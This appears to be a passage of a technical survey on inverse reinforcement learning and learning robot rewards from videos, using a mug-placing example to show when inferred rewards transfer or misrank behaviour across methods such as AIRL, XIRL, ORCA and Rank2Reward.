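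$$\min_u\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\bigl|d_X(x,x')-d_Y(y,y')\bigr|^2\,u_{xy}\,u_{x'y'}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are points in the demonstration, $y$ and $y'$ are points in the robot's attempt, and $u_{xy}$ is the share of weight that matches $x$ with $y$. The original method includes actions in each point, but the formula also works with states alone. The robot's reward at each step falls as that step's contribution to the mismatch grows.

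Suppose the mug in the video passes through positions 0, 10 and 30 centimetres along the counter and ends in the rack. The pairwise distances between these positions are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres. A robot that moves its mug through the same positions has a mismatch of zero. A robot that moves its mug through 0, −10 and −30 also has a mismatch of zero, because the pairwise distances are the same, but the counter ends at −30 and the mug falls on the floor. The inferred reward is therefore the same for both robots, even if the true return is 10 for the first and 0 for the second.

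The same ambiguity appeared when Fickinger and colleagues used a running cheetah to teach a simulated two-legged walker. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to move forward or backward. Both directions fit the cheetah's geometry, but the task was to move forward.

The theorem assumes that a distance-preserving match exists between the two problems and that it also preserves rewards, transition probabilities and starting conditions. The best-matching policy is then guaranteed to have the same geometry as an optimal policy, but it may not be optimal itself. This guarantee was enough in a mirrored maze, where every policy with that geometry was also optimal. The distance also ignores the order of events, so putting a mug into a rack looks the same as taking it out when only mug positions are compared.

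Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method with several seeds to find an optimal policy. This works if somebody can recognise the right result, which a person can do here by watching the walker for a few seconds. The match can't provide this information, although little is needed in this case.

### The same body with different odds

A reward can fail to transfer even when the states and actions stay exactly the same. Suppose an action leads to two states with probability one half each. Add $c$ to the reward for one state and subtract $c$ from the reward for the other. The average doesn't change, because this is next-state redistribution, so no amount of behaviour under these odds can reveal $c$. If the odds change to 0.6 and 0.4, the action gains

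$$0.6c-0.4c=0.2c$$

In the mug example, the action is reaching, and the two states are a mug in the rack, with a true value of 10, and a dropped mug, with a true value of 0.

| $c$ | Rack | Drop | Average at a 50% success rate | Average at a 60% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 5 | 8 |
| −15 | −5 | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The mat is worth 4 throughout. All three rewards make reaching the better choice with the old gripper. With the better gripper, a robot using the last reward switches to the mat, even though reaching has become more successful.

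A smaller change in the success rate only requires a $c$ of larger magnitude. If the success rate rises from 50% to 50.1%, the gain is $0.002c$, and $c=-600$ is enough to make the robot choose the mat.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. It arises for any behaviour model whose output is unchanged by next-state redistribution of the reward, which includes all three standard models, even if the dynamics change in only one state. For any behaviour the model produced under the old dynamics, some rewards that explain it equally well are as far apart under the new dynamics as the STARC distance allows. A reward inferred in the old setting is therefore not guaranteed to give the right optimal policy in the new one.

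In their example, an agent that steps right on a slippery grid moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. One reward gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, and if the signs are flipped for moving left, the two rewards are equivalent on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

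These examples use rewards that most people would consider absurd, such as 15 points for a dropped mug, so limiting the size of the reward helps. If the rack and the drop must each be worth between 0 and 10 and must average 5, then $c$ lies between −10 and 0. At a success rate of 51%, the inferred average for reaching is at least 4.9, which is more than the mat's 4, so the robot still reaches. At 60%, the average could be as low as 4, the same as the mat.

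*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a result of this kind for rewards that depend on the state and action. If the possible rewards are bounded and the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones, a robot trained on a reward learned from one noisy demonstrator loses only a little true return. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the loss relative to the range of true returns. For example, if the true returns of the robot's options differ by at most 0.01, a bounded error in the learned reward can still reverse their order, but the robot loses at most 0.01.

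Another way to avoid redistribution is to reward actions instead of outcomes, for example with 5 points for reaching and 4 for using the mat. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem on changed dynamics doesn't apply to such rewards, but that this makes little difference overall. In the mug example, the 5 points for reaching already include the old gripper's success rate, so a robot with a worn gripper that succeeds 30% of the time would still receive 5 points for reaching when it should receive 3.

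### A change in the discount

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for discount factors. If the demonstrator uses $\gamma_1$ and the robot uses a different factor $\gamma_2$, the demonstrator's behaviour can again fit rewards that are as far apart as possible for the robot, as long as actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

Suppose an agent can go straight to the end of a task or stop at an intermediate state on the way. Add $\gamma_1X$ to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtract $X$ from the reward for leaving it. This is potential shaping, so a demonstrator who discounts by $\gamma_1$ doesn't notice. For the robot, the value of going through the intermediate state changes by

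$$\gamma_1X-\gamma_2X=(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$$

With $\gamma_1=0.9$, $\gamma_2=0.99$ and $X=20$, the change is −1.8. If going through the intermediate state was truly better by 1 point, the robot now avoids that state.

A difference in frame rate can cause a mismatch like this. A discount of 0.99 per step leaves 74% of a reward's value after one second at 30 steps per second, but 90% at 10 steps per second. If a reward is learned at the video's frame rate and then used at a different control rate on the robot, the discount per second changes even if the discount per step stays the same.

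### Rewards that depend only on the state

If people care only about where the mug is, a reward can depend on the state alone. The gripper's success rate then stays in the dynamics, where it belongs. Fu and colleagues (2018) built adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, on this idea. As Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the robot's. The classifier's score for a step has two parts:

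$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The $h$ terms absorb potential shaping, and $g$ is the reward to transfer to a new setting. Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. Under their assumptions, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

One assumption is that the true reward really does depend only on the state. Another is that the source dynamics allow functions of the present state to be separated from functions of the next. The mug shows why the form of the reward isn't enough. Write $x$, $m$ and $z$ for the values of the rack, the mat and a drop. Someone who reaches with a 50% success rate, and whose noisy choices we know exactly, reveals only the difference between the average values of reaching and the mat:

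$$0.5x+0.5z-m=1$$

Values of 10, 4 and 0 satisfy this equation, and so do −5, 4 and 15. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, and they disagree as soon as the gripper improves.

Now suppose the person also has a firmer grip, which succeeds 80% of the time. Their choices then give a second equation, $0.8x+0.2z-m=4$. Subtracting the first equation gives $0.3(x-z)=3$, so the rack is worth 10 more than a drop. The mat is worth 4 more than a drop, and all three values are now determined up to an added constant. The dynamics of the source setting must produce enough different mixtures of outcomes to separate their values.

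Zhang and colleagues propose a test for when AIRL succeeds. Let $\mathbf P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, and $I$ the identity matrix. They argue that the reward transfers if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf P-I)=|\mathcal S|-1$$

and that randomly drawn transition matrices almost always pass when there are many states. The test can't be sufficient by itself. If all actions have the same effects, the demonstrator's choices contain no information about the reward, but the matrix can still pass.

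Several research groups have also found that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly in practice. Zhang and colleagues attribute this more to unstable training than to the method's design. They report much better transfer when they use one reinforcement learning algorithm in the source setting and a more sample-efficient one in the target setting. Unstable training may explain some failures, but changing algorithms wouldn't help in a kitchen where the outcomes can't be separated.

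### Demonstrations in two settings

A demonstrator in a second kitchen, with the same reward but an 80% success rate, would have given the same second equation for the mug as the firmer grip did. Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that observing two demonstrators with different dynamics or discounts can determine a reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition for this into one that a computer can check.

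They start from a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model. If we know this person's policy $\pi$, we can choose any number $v(s)$ for the value of each state, and exactly one reward fits:

$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

One demonstrator therefore leaves $|\mathcal S|$ numbers undetermined. A second demonstrator with the same reward gives another expression for $r(s,a)$, with different dynamics and a different set of values. Setting the two expressions equal gives a linear system with one equation for each state and action and $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns in total. The system can never fix an added constant in the reward, but it determines the rest when its matrix has rank $2|\mathcal S|-1$.

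The condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of settings with 18 states and 5 actions. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward in a 100-square grid from two demonstrators whose moves went astray at different rates. The undetermined constant is harmless in the never-ending tasks they study, but it could matter when attempts differ in length.

No number of demonstrators is enough if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the demonstrators' actions. Suppose a reward adds 5 points whenever the sun shines into the kitchen. The person's actions don't affect those points, so their behaviour can't reveal them. In a laboratory with the same kind of window, the extra points would do no harm. But if the laboratory's light comes from a lamp with a switch, the robot could learn to turn on the lamp instead of moving the mug.

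Rolland and colleagues also give a condition for transfer to one new setting. The reward transfers if a demonstrator in that setting would reveal nothing further about it, even if the reward isn't fully determined. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, demonstrators under four wind distributions were enough for transfer to new distributions, although the reward was not fully determined. The lamp example fails this condition because a person with a switch would reveal whether they wanted the light on.

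### How different the settings must be

Even when the rank condition is met, errors in real data can make the inferred reward inaccurate. If the person's success rates in the two kitchens are 50% and 80%, an error of 0.1 in the measured difference between the two equations changes the inferred gap between the rack and a drop by $0.1/0.3\approx0.33$. With success rates of 50% and 51%, the rank condition still holds, but the same error changes the inferred gap by $0.1/0.01=10$, which is as large as the gap itself.

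Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an extreme case with two states, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Actions have no effect in one source setting and hardly any in the other, so both demonstrators behave almost optimally even for the true reward multiplied by −1. Although the rank condition holds, a robot trained on the reversed reward in a third setting, where actions matter, tends to leave the state worth 1 whenever it can.

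They measure how different two settings are by the angle between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetected. Changes that add a constant belong to both sets, so the smallest angle is always zero and the next one, $\theta_2$, is the one that matters. If both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new setting is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

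where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the task and on how noisy the demonstrators are. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. The constants can be enormous. In the version for the standard entropy bonus, one factor grows exponentially with the effective length of the task, so the guarantee is of little practical use for long tasks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that it covers the worst case.

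In one set of experiments, demonstrators crossed a grid in two settings, with the wind blowing north in one and east in the other. When the winds were stronger, the settings differed more, and the inferred rewards transferred better to a setting with a wind blowing south and to one with relabelled actions. Each demonstrator supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations.

### Choosing what to demonstrate

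If demonstrations are expensive, the laboratory should choose settings that reveal what it doesn't yet know, such as a kitchen where the rack is already full.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose settings this way in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, a maze has three goals. If the maze is fixed, the demonstrator always goes to the nearest goal, so the other two never appear in the data. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and finds the maze where the best policy for that distribution has the highest expected loss. The demonstrator then gives a demonstration in that maze. Rearranging the walls over three rounds revealed all three goals.

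*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a guarantee. The method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration under the dynamics that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. After the initial stage, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. For new dynamics, the bound has an extra term for anything the available ones could not reveal.

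One test used random tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 sets of dynamics to choose from. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the worst loss across 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100. In the "even" column, the available dynamics all differed from each other by similar amounts, and in the "uneven" column, some were much more alike than others.

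| Method | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Selection by Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning from one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several sets of dynamics mattered most when they differed evenly from one another. Choosing among them mattered more when the differences were uneven. The last two rows weaken the older argument that a reward transfers better than a copied policy, because the copied policy did better in both columns when the demonstrations came from only one set of dynamics.

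The method also did well in mazes. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Under the assumed behaviour model, a demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. A real person would probably stop and ask about the problem rather than wander.

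### What one human video provides

A single kitchen video meets few of these conditions. The correspondence between viewpoints holds wherever both cameras can see what matters for the task. For the mug, it is also reasonable to assume that the reward depends only on the state, since people mostly care where the mug ends up.

The results on two demonstrators and on active selection assume noisy demonstrators with recorded actions, in settings that have known dynamics and the same states and actions as the target. The video shows only one successful attempt, without recorded actions. Nobody has measured how often the person would drop the mug, and a hand and a gripper have different sets of actions. A large collection of videos from different kitchens would add variety, including some full racks, but it would still lack the actions and the dynamics. The people in it might also want different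 things.

How much this matters depends on the robot's reliability. Suppose we accept from the video that a mug in the rack is worth 10, and assume a dropped mug is worth 0. The mat's inferred value could still be anything from 0 to 10. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time will reach for the rack unless that value is above 9.5, so almost any guess leads to the right choice. A robot that succeeds half the time will choose correctly only if the guess is below 5.

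## Rewards learned from successful videos alone

Many methods that learn a reward from video use only recordings of successful attempts. They measure something that good executions have in common, such as getting closer to completing the task over time, and reward the robot for it. They don't look for a reward that makes the person's choices optimal. This approach trains the robot well only if the measure, summed over whole attempts, ranks behaviour in the same order as the true return.

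### Distance to the goal in a learned embedding

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that a program can compare images by the distance between their embeddings. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) used videos of several different bodies doing the same task to train an embedding in which distance reflects how far the task has advanced.

Their training method, *temporal cycle-consistency*, makes a round trip between two videos. It starts at frame $t$ of video A, whose embedding is $a_t$. It averages the embeddings $b_k$ of video B, giving the most weight to those closest to $a_t$, and then looks for the average $\tilde b$ back in video A:

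$$\tilde b=\sum_k\alpha_k b_k,\quad\alpha_k\propto e^{-\lVert a_t-b_k\rVert^2}$$

$$\mu=\sum_k\beta_k\,k,\quad\beta_k\propto e^{-\lVert\tilde b-a_k\rVert^2}$$

The weights in each sum add up to one, so $\mu$ is the average frame number at which the trip ends. Training reduces the error $(\mu-t)^2$.

Suppose both videos have three frames: an empty hand arrives, the hand holds a mug, and the empty hand leaves. If the network gives the first and last frames the same embedding and the middle frame a distant one, a round trip from frame 1 ends at frames 1 and 3 with equal weight. Then $\mu=2$ and the error is 1. To reduce the error, the network has to detect a difference between the first and last frames, such as the mug in the rack. The round trip requires two videos, so the kitchen recording alone isn't enough.

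After training, the network $\phi$ stays fixed. The goal $g$ is the average embedding of the videos' last frames, $\kappa$ sets the scale, and the reward is

$$\hat r(o)=-\frac1\kappa\lVert\phi(o)-g\rVert^2$$

In a long attempt, the return depends mostly on where the mug ends up. For the reward to correctly rank policies that mix the three outcomes, the squared distances for the rack, the mat and a dropped mug would have to be in the ratio 0 : 6 : 10, to match true returns of 10, 4 and 0. The training doesn't ensure this. A mug that topples over beside the rack may look closer to the goal than an upright mug on a mat at the far end of the counter, and the reward would then rank the two failures in the wrong order. Zakka and colleagues show a related case, in which an arm collides with a drawer instead of opening it. The learned reward gives partial credit for moving towards the drawer, while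 the true reward stays at zero.

The researchers tested the method in a flat simulated world where an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a marked zone. They used four agents: three sticks of different lengths and one with a gripper. Each had 1,000 demonstrations, which averaged 48 frames for the longest stick and 111 for the gripper. The researchers learned a reward from the demonstrations of three agents and used it to train the remaining one, which did better than with three other kinds of learned reward. With a reward learned from videos of people, a simulated arm also learned to push an object with less practice than it needed with the environment's own reward.

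In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) found that this method performs worse when the videos don't look like the robot's surroundings. Even successful attempts then get low rewards, because their images are far from the goal images. In their own method, GraphIRL, a detector draws a box around each object, and the network receives only the boxes' corners and the distances between their centres, not the pixels. The network computes features for each object and each pair of objects. GraphIRL then uses the same round trips and distance reward as the earlier method.

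Kumar and colleagues learned rewards from 162 to 256 human videos per task. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm for 15 trials per method and task.

| Task on the real arm | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Reach a marked spot | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 53% | 60% |

Bounding boxes make some failures easier to detect but hide others. In one failed push, the cube never moved and GraphIRL's measure of progress stayed flat, while the image-based measures rose. But an upside-down mug can fill the same box as an upright one, and any reward computed from the boxes alone is then the same for both.

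### Turning progress into reward

Distance to the goal is easy to convert into *progress*, a number that is 0 at the start of a task and 1 at the end. Suppose one robot puts the mug in the rack and leaves it there, and another quickly brings the mug to just above the rack and holds it there.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Summed progress | Summed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
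| Hovering | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

If the reward is progress itself, hovering scores higher at first, because the finishing robot falls 0.4 behind at step 2 and makes up only 0.1 at each later step. Over $T$ steps, finishing earns $T-1.5$ and hovering earns $0.9(T-1)$, so the two tie at six steps and finishing is ahead from the seventh.

That assumes the robot keeps collecting reward after it finishes. If the episode ends when the mug is in the rack, finishing earns 1.5 in total, while hovering earns another 0.9 every step, so longer episodes make the problem worse. Rewards based on negative distance avoid this because they amount to subtracting 1 from progress at every step. A hovering robot then loses 0.1 per step until it finishes.

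If the reward is the change in progress, the intermediate values cancel and the return is the final progress minus the initial progress. Finishing then earns a return of 1, compared with 0.9 for hovering, however long the episode lasts. This is potential-based shaping with progress as the potential and no discount. Shaping does not change how behaviors rank when it is added to a true reward and the final potential is zero. Here there is no other reward, so the final potential determines the ranking.

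Summed change therefore ranks policies correctly only if final progress is proportional to true value, apart from an added constant. Suppose a policy that tries to lower the mug into the rack succeeds half the time and otherwise drops the mug, which returns progress to 0. That policy averages 0.5, while one that hovers still earns 0.9.

### An invariant reward from five demonstrations

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses hovering near a target as its example of reward hacking. Its system, FLORA, combines object positions with reward shaping. FLORA tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, and expresses their positions relative to the objects so that a new camera angle or starting position has little effect.

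A language model then writes a short program that converts these positions into progress, and a numerical optimiser tunes the program's thresholds and weights on three of the five demonstrations. Each program's score depends on how well it identifies the stages of the task, how consistently the progress it computes rises with time, and how rarely the shaping reward is negative. The other two demonstrations help show whether the program works on videos it wasn't tuned on, and the language model revises the program based on the results.

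The robot's reward is the change in a learned progress estimate, plus 1 for success. A separate classifier detects success, so the progress estimate speeds up training but doesn't define the task. Xu and colleagues prove that, in tasks that continue forever with discounted rewards, the combined reward has the same optimal policies as the success reward alone.

They also add *milestones*, bonuses for the highest level of progress so far, which the robot keeps even if it later drops the object. Without them, an attempt that fails at the last moment scores about the same as one that never started. But in an episode that ends, these bonuses can make a policy that succeeds less often score higher. Suppose they total 1 for a mug placed in the rack and 0.8 for a mug that only gets above it. A cautious policy succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the mug on the counter. A reckless policy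 succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise drops the mug from above the rack. If we add up success, change in progress and milestones, and ignore the discount, the cautious policy averages $0.6\times3=1.8$ and the reckless one $0.5\times3+0.5\times0.8=1.9$.

Xu and colleagues tested the ranking on eight simulated tasks. For each task, they compared the learned ranking of ten successful attempts, ten partly successful ones and ten random ones with the ranking given by the simulator's hand-written reward. The correlation averaged 0.80, against 0.53 for the best competing method. It fell to 0.57 when objects started in new positions, 0.67 when the camera moved and 0.53 when the objects' colour and size changed, but was still higher than that of any competing method in each case.

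After 20 minutes of practice, a real robot arm opened a box in 20 trials out of 20. The researchers then kept the robot's body the same and reused the reward for new positions, a camera turned by almost 45 degrees and two unfamiliar boxes. After 30 minutes of practice on each variant, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 trials out of 20.

Five demonstrations are enough only if they are varied. In a lever-pulling task, the correlation for new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the range of positions.

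### Frame order as progress

A video also contains information about progress in the order of its frames. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, take two frames from the same video and train a score $u$ to be higher for the later one. They use the formula for noisy choice, with scores in place of returns. If the starting frame has a score of 0, the reward for an image is the logarithm of the modelled probability that it shows progress beyond the start:

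$$\hat r(o)=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(o)}}$$

The order of the frames doesn't determine the gaps between their scores, because the later frame always ranks higher, however small the gap. Holding the mug above the rack could score 0.9 or 0.7, since both fit between 0.5 and 1. But over the four steps in the table, hovering totals 2.7 if that score is 0.9 and 2.1 if it is 0.7, while finishing totals 2.5, so the choice of score determines which behavior earns more.

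The method also assumes that progress rises throughout a good execution. Yang, Tjia and colleagues justify this by assuming that the true reward is positive in every state, but that isn't enough. If each of three steps earns 1 point, the return still to come falls from 3 at the start to 1 before the last step. It rises if, for example, only completion is rewarded and later rewards count for less. With 10 points for completion and a discount factor of 0.9, the return still to come is 8.1, 9 and 10 in the last three steps.

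Some good executions also involve going backwards. Xu and colleagues describe a peg that jams in a hole, so the robot has to pull it partway out before trying again. If the reward is the change in progress, the robot loses reward as it withdraws the peg and regains it when the peg goes in. Without discounting, the loss and gain cancel out, but a robot that hasn't yet learned that it will regain the reward may avoid withdrawing the peg. Their other example is a table whose four legs can be attached in any order. If every demonstration uses the same order, the learned reward discourages other orders.

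*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* explains that when a method measures progress by the time left in the video, a pause makes every earlier frame seem further from the goal. The paper's reward, based on predicted object motion, scores each step separately, so a pause affects only the frames where it happens. Measuring progress by frame order is also less sensitive to pauses, since a pause doesn't change which frame came first.

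A more serious problem appears when the robot leaves the states in the videos. Yang, Tjia and colleagues trained their ranking on 20 paths through a maze and found high scores in areas that no demonstrator had entered. Moving towards higher scores didn't necessarily lead to the goal. They therefore added a classifier $D$ that learns to distinguish the demonstrator's images from the robot's:

$$\hat r(o)=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(o)}}+\alpha\log\frac{D(o)}{1-D(o)}$$

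The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises images that are more typical of the robot than of the demonstrator. A real robot arm trained with the combined reward learned to sweep every object off a table and to open a drawer. When trained with a reward from the classifier alone, it left 60% of the objects on the table and did not learn to open the drawer. However, the classifier is sensitive to changes in the background, and Yang, Tjia and colleagues list the difference between human and robot bodies as an unsolved problem. With the kitchen video, the classifier could penalise the gripper because it does not look like a hand.

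*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained score with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The method gives the model the first frame of a clip followed by the others in random order, and trains it to put them back in order. The shuffling prevents the model from ranking frames by their position in the input.

Every 15 steps while the robot practises, the method takes the robot's last 15 images, shuffles all but the first, and has the model order them. The robot's only reward is Spearman's correlation between the model's order and the true order, averaged over two shuffles.

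This reward depends on whether the images move steadily forward, but not on how far they get. Its returns would rank behaviour correctly if every such window of forward movement were equally valuable. Suppose a robot slowly pushes the mug towards the rack for 13 scored frames and jerks it back to the start in the last one. If the model orders the images correctly, 13 frames are off by one rank and the last is off by 13, so the correlation is

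$$1-\frac{6\,(13\cdot1^2+13^2)}{14\,(14^2-1)}=0.6$$

A robot that finishes the task in two windows earns 2. After that, its images stop changing and it earns about zero on average. A robot that keeps pulling the mug back earns 2.4 in four windows and can continue indefinitely.

Maksyuta and colleagues tested a milder version by joining forward and reversed pieces of expert videos. With one-second windows, the total reward rose steadily even though the scene went back and forth. Windows of three to five seconds largely removed the effect, but much longer windows averaged the signal to nearly zero.

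On three levels of a Game Boy puzzle game, *Rank-Then-Act* had success rates of 100%, 72% and 32%, compared with 60%, 20% and 13% for Rank2Reward. With a model trained on videos of people assembling sofas, the success rate was still 100% on the easiest level but only 7% on the next. In simulated robot tasks, *Rank-Then-Act* did better than the frame-order part of Rank2Reward but worse than the version with the classifier. Maksyuta and colleagues suggest that it did worse because the model sometimes gave high scores to attempts in which the robot moved plausibly but failed.

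### Matching the whole sequence

Some tasks have steps that must happen in a particular order, such as picking up a stick before using it to push a bottle. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn a reward for such tasks from one recording. Earlier methods match individual frames of the robot's attempt with frames of the demonstration. For each of three matching rules, the paper gives an example of behaviour on which the rule fails.

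| Matching rule | Behaviour that scores too well |
|---|---|
| Optimal transport: find the closest overall match, in any order | Going through the stages in reverse |
| Dynamic time warping: keep the order, with any number of frames per stage | Waiting at an early stage until nearly the end |
| Temporal optimal transport: match only frames at similar times | Moving too slowly to reach the later stages |

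Their own reward, ORCA, treats every frame of the demonstration as a stage. Let $d(o_t,v_j)$ be the distance between the robot's image at time $t$ and frame $j$ of the video. The match between them is $m_j(t)=e^{-\lambda d(o_t,v_j)}$, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. ORCA then computes $c_j(t)$, which measures how well the robot has covered the first $j$ frames in order by time $t$:

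$$c_j(t)=\max\bigl(m_j(t)\,c_{j-1}(t),\;c_j(t-1)\bigr)$$

The maximum lets the robot keep credit for a stage after leaving it. The product means that a stage counts only to the extent that the robot has covered the earlier ones. For a video with $n$ frames, the reward at time $t$ is

$$\hat r_t=m_n(t)\,c_{n-1}(t)$$

The robot earns the reward only if it is at the final stage now and has gone through the others first. If it goes through the stages in reverse, it reaches the final stage too early and earns almost nothing.

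Huey and colleagues prove that covering a missed stage, or moving on from one stage to the next, raises the reward at that moment. The proofs compare nearly identical attempts at a single time, so they don't show that total returns rank all attempts correctly. That would require every demonstrated stage to be necessary and achievable, and an attempt's value to depend on how long the task stays finished. Match scores would also have to be close to 1 for completed stages and close to 0 for skipped ones.

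A robot can earn credit for a stage it skipped if its behavior looks similar enough to that stage. When Huey and colleagues trained a robot on ORCA alone, it pushed the bottle directly with its arm instead of using the stick. The arm started close to the stick, so the early stages already matched in part. Suppose this shortcut earns 0.6 per step from the third step, while using the stick earns 1 per step from the seventh. The shortcut then earns more over ten steps (4.8 versus 4) but less over 20 (10.8 versus 14).

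To fix this, they spent the first half of training on temporal optimal transport, which makes the robot give each stage equal time. In the stick task, this raised the return from 0.46 to 1.25, where 1 is the return of the expert that produced the demonstration. The return counts how long the task stays completed, so a robot that finishes faster than the expert can exceed 1.

Across ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation problems, ORCA averaged a score of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. Most of each demonstration ran at five to ten times its original speed, which is a disadvantage for methods that require the robot to match the demonstration's pace. The gains varied by task. ORCA scored 0.88 for closing a door but 0.00 for pushing a small object, where image distances are noisy and simply counting completed stages did slightly better.

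All these demonstrations came from the same kind of robot. A human video may contain stages that the robot can't reach, such as a hand holding a bunch of pens. If every attempt matches that stage equally badly, say at 0.1, all returns shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same. But an attempt in which the gripper holds two pens at once might match at 0.2, which would double its reward even if the gripper then drops one.

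### Likelihood under a video predictor

A model that predicts the next frame of a successful video can also provide a reward, by scoring how well the robot's images fit its predictions. Yang, Zu and colleagues call their version XIPER and designed it for robots that look different from the demonstrator. A translation network $F$ first redraws each robot image in the style of the demonstrator's videos. The reward is then the log-likelihood of the current image given up to $k=16$ earlier ones:

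$$\hat r_t=\log p\bigl(F(o_t)\mid F(o_{t-k}),\dots,F(o_{t-1})\bigr)$$

The sum of these terms over an attempt approximates the log probability that the predictor assigns to the whole translated video. The returns therefore rank attempts correctly if more probable videos always show better attempts.

Standing still can violate this condition. Suppose the people in the videos often pause before they reach for the mug, so the predictor gives another motionless frame a probability of 0.5. A moving frame is harder to predict and gets 0.2, and a frame after the mug is in the rack gets 0.9. Over ten steps, a robot that never moves has a return of $10\ln0.5\approx-6.9$. A robot that puts the mug in the rack in five steps and then rests has a return of $5\ln0.2+5\ln0.9\approx-8.6$. Finishing scores higher only if the episode lasts at least 13 steps.

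XIPER also adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. Without it, the robots did better in some tasks but much worse in others, including one where a simulated cheetah has to run.

XIPER achieved the highest true return in most of 11 simulated tasks in which the robot differed from the demonstrator in colour or had a thicker body. A predictor without translation worked fairly well with a new colour but failed with the thicker body. The quality of the translation mattered most in precise tasks. A slightly worse translation made pole balancing fail completely but had little or no effect on running tasks.

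Yang, Zu and colleagues also translated images of a real arm into the style of a simulator, which removed irrelevant details such as cables. The resulting rewards followed the true ones in recordings of random movements, but the researchers didn't use these rewards to train a robot.

The translation network learns from random behaviour in both settings. For the mug task, this would mean filming the person moving at random in the kitchen as well as doing the task. Random movements rarely put a mug in a rack, so the network would have few examples of the images that matter most.

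### How these methods rank failures

Successful videos contain no failures, such as dropped mugs, so even fitting them perfectly does not determine how the learned reward scores failures. Those scores come from the method's assumptions, such as which features it uses and what kinds of function it can learn.

Xu and colleagues provide direct evidence of this. They replaced FLORA's program with a neural network that received the same tracked points and was trained towards the same objectives. Both versions learned only from successes. On new successful attempts, the network's correlation with time was slightly higher than the program's (0.99 versus 0.97), but its correlation with the true ranking of successful, partly successful and random attempts was lower (0.60 versus 0.80).

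The methods can also rank the same two failures for different reasons. In one attempt, the robot sets the mug upright on a mat at the far end of the counter. In the other, it carries the mug over the rack and drops it, and the mug topples beside the rack.

| Method | What decides between the two failures | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL | Which images look more like a mug in the rack | Toppled mug |
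| GraphIRL | Which arrangement of boxes is closer to the goal | Toppled mug |
| Frame order | Which images resemble later moments in the videos | Unclear |
| ORCA | How many stages the robot covered, and how close it is to the last | Toppled mug |
| XIPER | Which film is less surprising, frame by frame | Unclear |

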